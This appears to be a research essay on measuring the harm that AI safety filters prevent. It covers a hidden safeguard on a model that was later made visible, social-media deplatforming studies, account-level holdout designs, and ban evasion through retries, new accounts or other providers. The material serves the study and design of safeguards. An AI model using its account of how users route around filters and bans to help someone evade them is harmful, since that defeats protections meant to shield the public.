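Users can react to a filter only if they know or suspect that it is there. On 11 June 2026, two days after the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic announced that a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 would replace the hidden safeguard that weakened answers about building frontier language models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes the company's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

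In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic says it hid the safeguard so that it could release the model quickly with very few false alarms. A visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to be robust to users' probing, while a hidden one can have a narrower target. Anthropic now calls this the wrong tradeoff. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

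Users who don't know that the company has weakened an answer have less reason to retry, give up or go elsewhere, although a poor answer might still send them to another model. A holdout of individual requests would therefore come closer to measuring the total effect of a hidden safeguard than of a visible one. Once users see a notice, the total depends on how many retry, how many stop asking and how many leave, so two filters that stop the same requests can prevent different amounts of harm if only one is visible.

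Comparing harm before and after 11 June wouldn't isolate the effect of making the safeguard visible. The change also replaced a weakened answer from Fable 5 with an ordinary answer from Opus 4.8, and may have changed which requests the safeguard caught. Both periods were also short, because the hidden version had run for only about two days and Anthropic suspended the whole model on 12 June. The system card had disclosed the hidden safeguard at launch, so users could know that it existed without knowing when it was active. Some may have stopped trusting answers that it hadn't touched.

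A company could run a less drastic experiment by randomly varying the wording of its notices. In Kireyev's data for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals lowered the share of users who continued by 16.6 percentage points and long ones by 9.6. Length wasn't randomised, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the requests that got short and long refusals.

### Where people go after a ban

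Most research on displacement has studied social media. Reddit restricted one toxic community, r/The_Donald, and banned another, r/Incels, and both moved to websites of their own. In *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues found that daily posts fell by 55% in the r/The_Donald community and 73% in the r/Incels community after the moves. Posts per user rose, but mainly because the people who moved had already been the most active. Users whom the researchers could match by username posted less after moving.

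In the Donald Trump community, the toxic share of posts about its favourite targets rose by 42%. Even if the share had risen that much across all its posts, the number of toxic posts would have fallen by about a third, because the community made only 45% as many posts as before (0.45 × 1.42 = 0.64).

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) examined Parler's shutdown after the January 2021 riot at the US Capitol, using panels that recorded what 112,705 people did across many sites. While Parler was offline, other fringe networks such as Gab and Rumble grew, and total activity on fringe social media increased.

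The two studies' results may differ partly because the first followed each community to a single new site, while the panels covered many. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit, since its data cover only one possible destination, the site Voat. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) looked beyond a single site and also found a benefit, with bans reducing the total attention that rule-breaking influencers get online.

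Displacement can even be good for people. *Does Content Moderation Lead Users Away from Fringe Movements?* (2025) reports that after Reddit banned some fringe communities for men, some of their users joined a forum for people trying to leave such movements.

Displacement is probably easier for users of AI models than for banned communities, which have to rebuild their audience. Someone who wants instructions needs only one other source that will provide them. The harm then depends on how good that source is. The filters on Fable models are meant to block abilities that weaker models lack, so a user who turns to a weaker model may get help that is less dangerous.

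### Making the account the unit

To capture retries and deterrence, the company can count each account's harmful responses over several weeks, in both screened and unscreened traffic. When the router first selects a request from an account, the company decides at random whether to keep the filter off for that account from then on. It has to decide then because the filter can change which requests the account sends later.

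In the retry example, holdout accounts would get 1,000 harmful responses per 100,000 screened requests. Filtered accounts would get 200 from those requests and another 300 through retries. The difference is 500, which is the correct number prevented. Harmful responses that both groups would have got anyway cancel out. In the deterrence example, the method would give an estimate of 1,000 prevented, which is correct as long as each block deterred only the user it stopped.

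This design relies on *partial interference*, which means that a block can affect other requests from the same account but not requests from other accounts. If colleagues warn each other about the filter, the company could assign whole organisations instead. It could also use a two-stage design by Hudgens and Halloran, which *Spillover Effects in Cluster Randomized Trials with Noncompliance* (2018) describes as randomising first groups and then individuals. For example, the company might switch the filter off for 5% of accounts in some organisations and 50% in others. If accounts that keep the filter behave differently in the two sets of organisations, their colleagues' blocks are affecting them. But half the accounts in some organisations would be unfiltered, which is hard to justify for conversations that other people rarely see. (On Facebook, where deleting a comment seemed to affect other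 participants, the threads were public.)

Randomising by account also requires more data, about 5.5 times as many requests in the earlier calculation. In Kireyev's GPT-3.5 Turbo estimate, treating every conversation as independent gave a range of 6.0 to 10.3 points, while grouping conversations by user to account for repeated users gave −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev notes that grouping corrects the margin of error but doesn't remove the interference.

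The company also has to choose how long to follow each account. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) reports that after internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, its users quickly moved to the messaging service Telegram but returned when the forum did. A study that stopped after a few days would have made the move look permanent. But longer follow-up leaves holdout accounts unfiltered for longer, and a company that deletes conversations after 30 days has to grade each retry within that time.

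Linking repeated attempts avoids the need for a holdout. The company replays the blocked requests and counts 800 harmful answers, then subtracts later cases in which the same account got the same harmful help. If it finds all 300 of those cases, it estimates that the filter prevented 500 harmful answers, but if it finds only 200, it estimates 600. Linking reduces users' privacy because the company has to keep and compare their conversations. It can also overcorrect, because some users would have asked again even after getting an answer.

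### New accounts and users who leave

Suppose that of the 300 users who get the help after all, 100 use the same account, 100 open a new one and 100 go to another company. A holdout by account would give an estimate of 700 prevented responses. The correct figure is 600 for the company's own model and 500 overall.

Companies can find some of the new accounts that banned users open. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (2022) studied 8,551 pairs of Wikipedia accounts, each a banned account and the next one its owner opened. When its software ranked the earlier accounts that might match a new account, the correct match nearly always came first. But the data include only evaders whom somebody had already identified, and Wikipedia editors leave a public trail of edits to compare, while an account that sends one or two requests leaves much less.

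In February 2026, a person OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it found the killer's second account only after the killer's name became public. The company said police would have learned of the account's activity if its new measures had been in place (CP24, 2026).

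When a user leaves, the log records only that their requests stopped. Users who stay may also be getting the same help elsewhere. Without outside evidence, the number of harmful responses prevented overall in this example could be from 0 to 700, because any of the 700 users whom the company never saw succeed might have found another source.

Researchers who can see both the old site and the new one still miss some users who move. *Understanding Online Migration Decisions Following the Banning of Radical Communities* (2022) notes that it would wrongly count users who changed their names or only read posts on the new site as having stayed on Reddit. It also finds that more toxic users moved more often, so the users researchers miss may be the ones who matter most.

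A panel like the one in the Parler study could follow people between AI models, but serious misuse is rare. If each of its 112,705 members sent one request, and their requests resembled those in the invented log, the filter would prevent a harmful response for only about 90 of them. People planning serious harm would also have good reason not to join.
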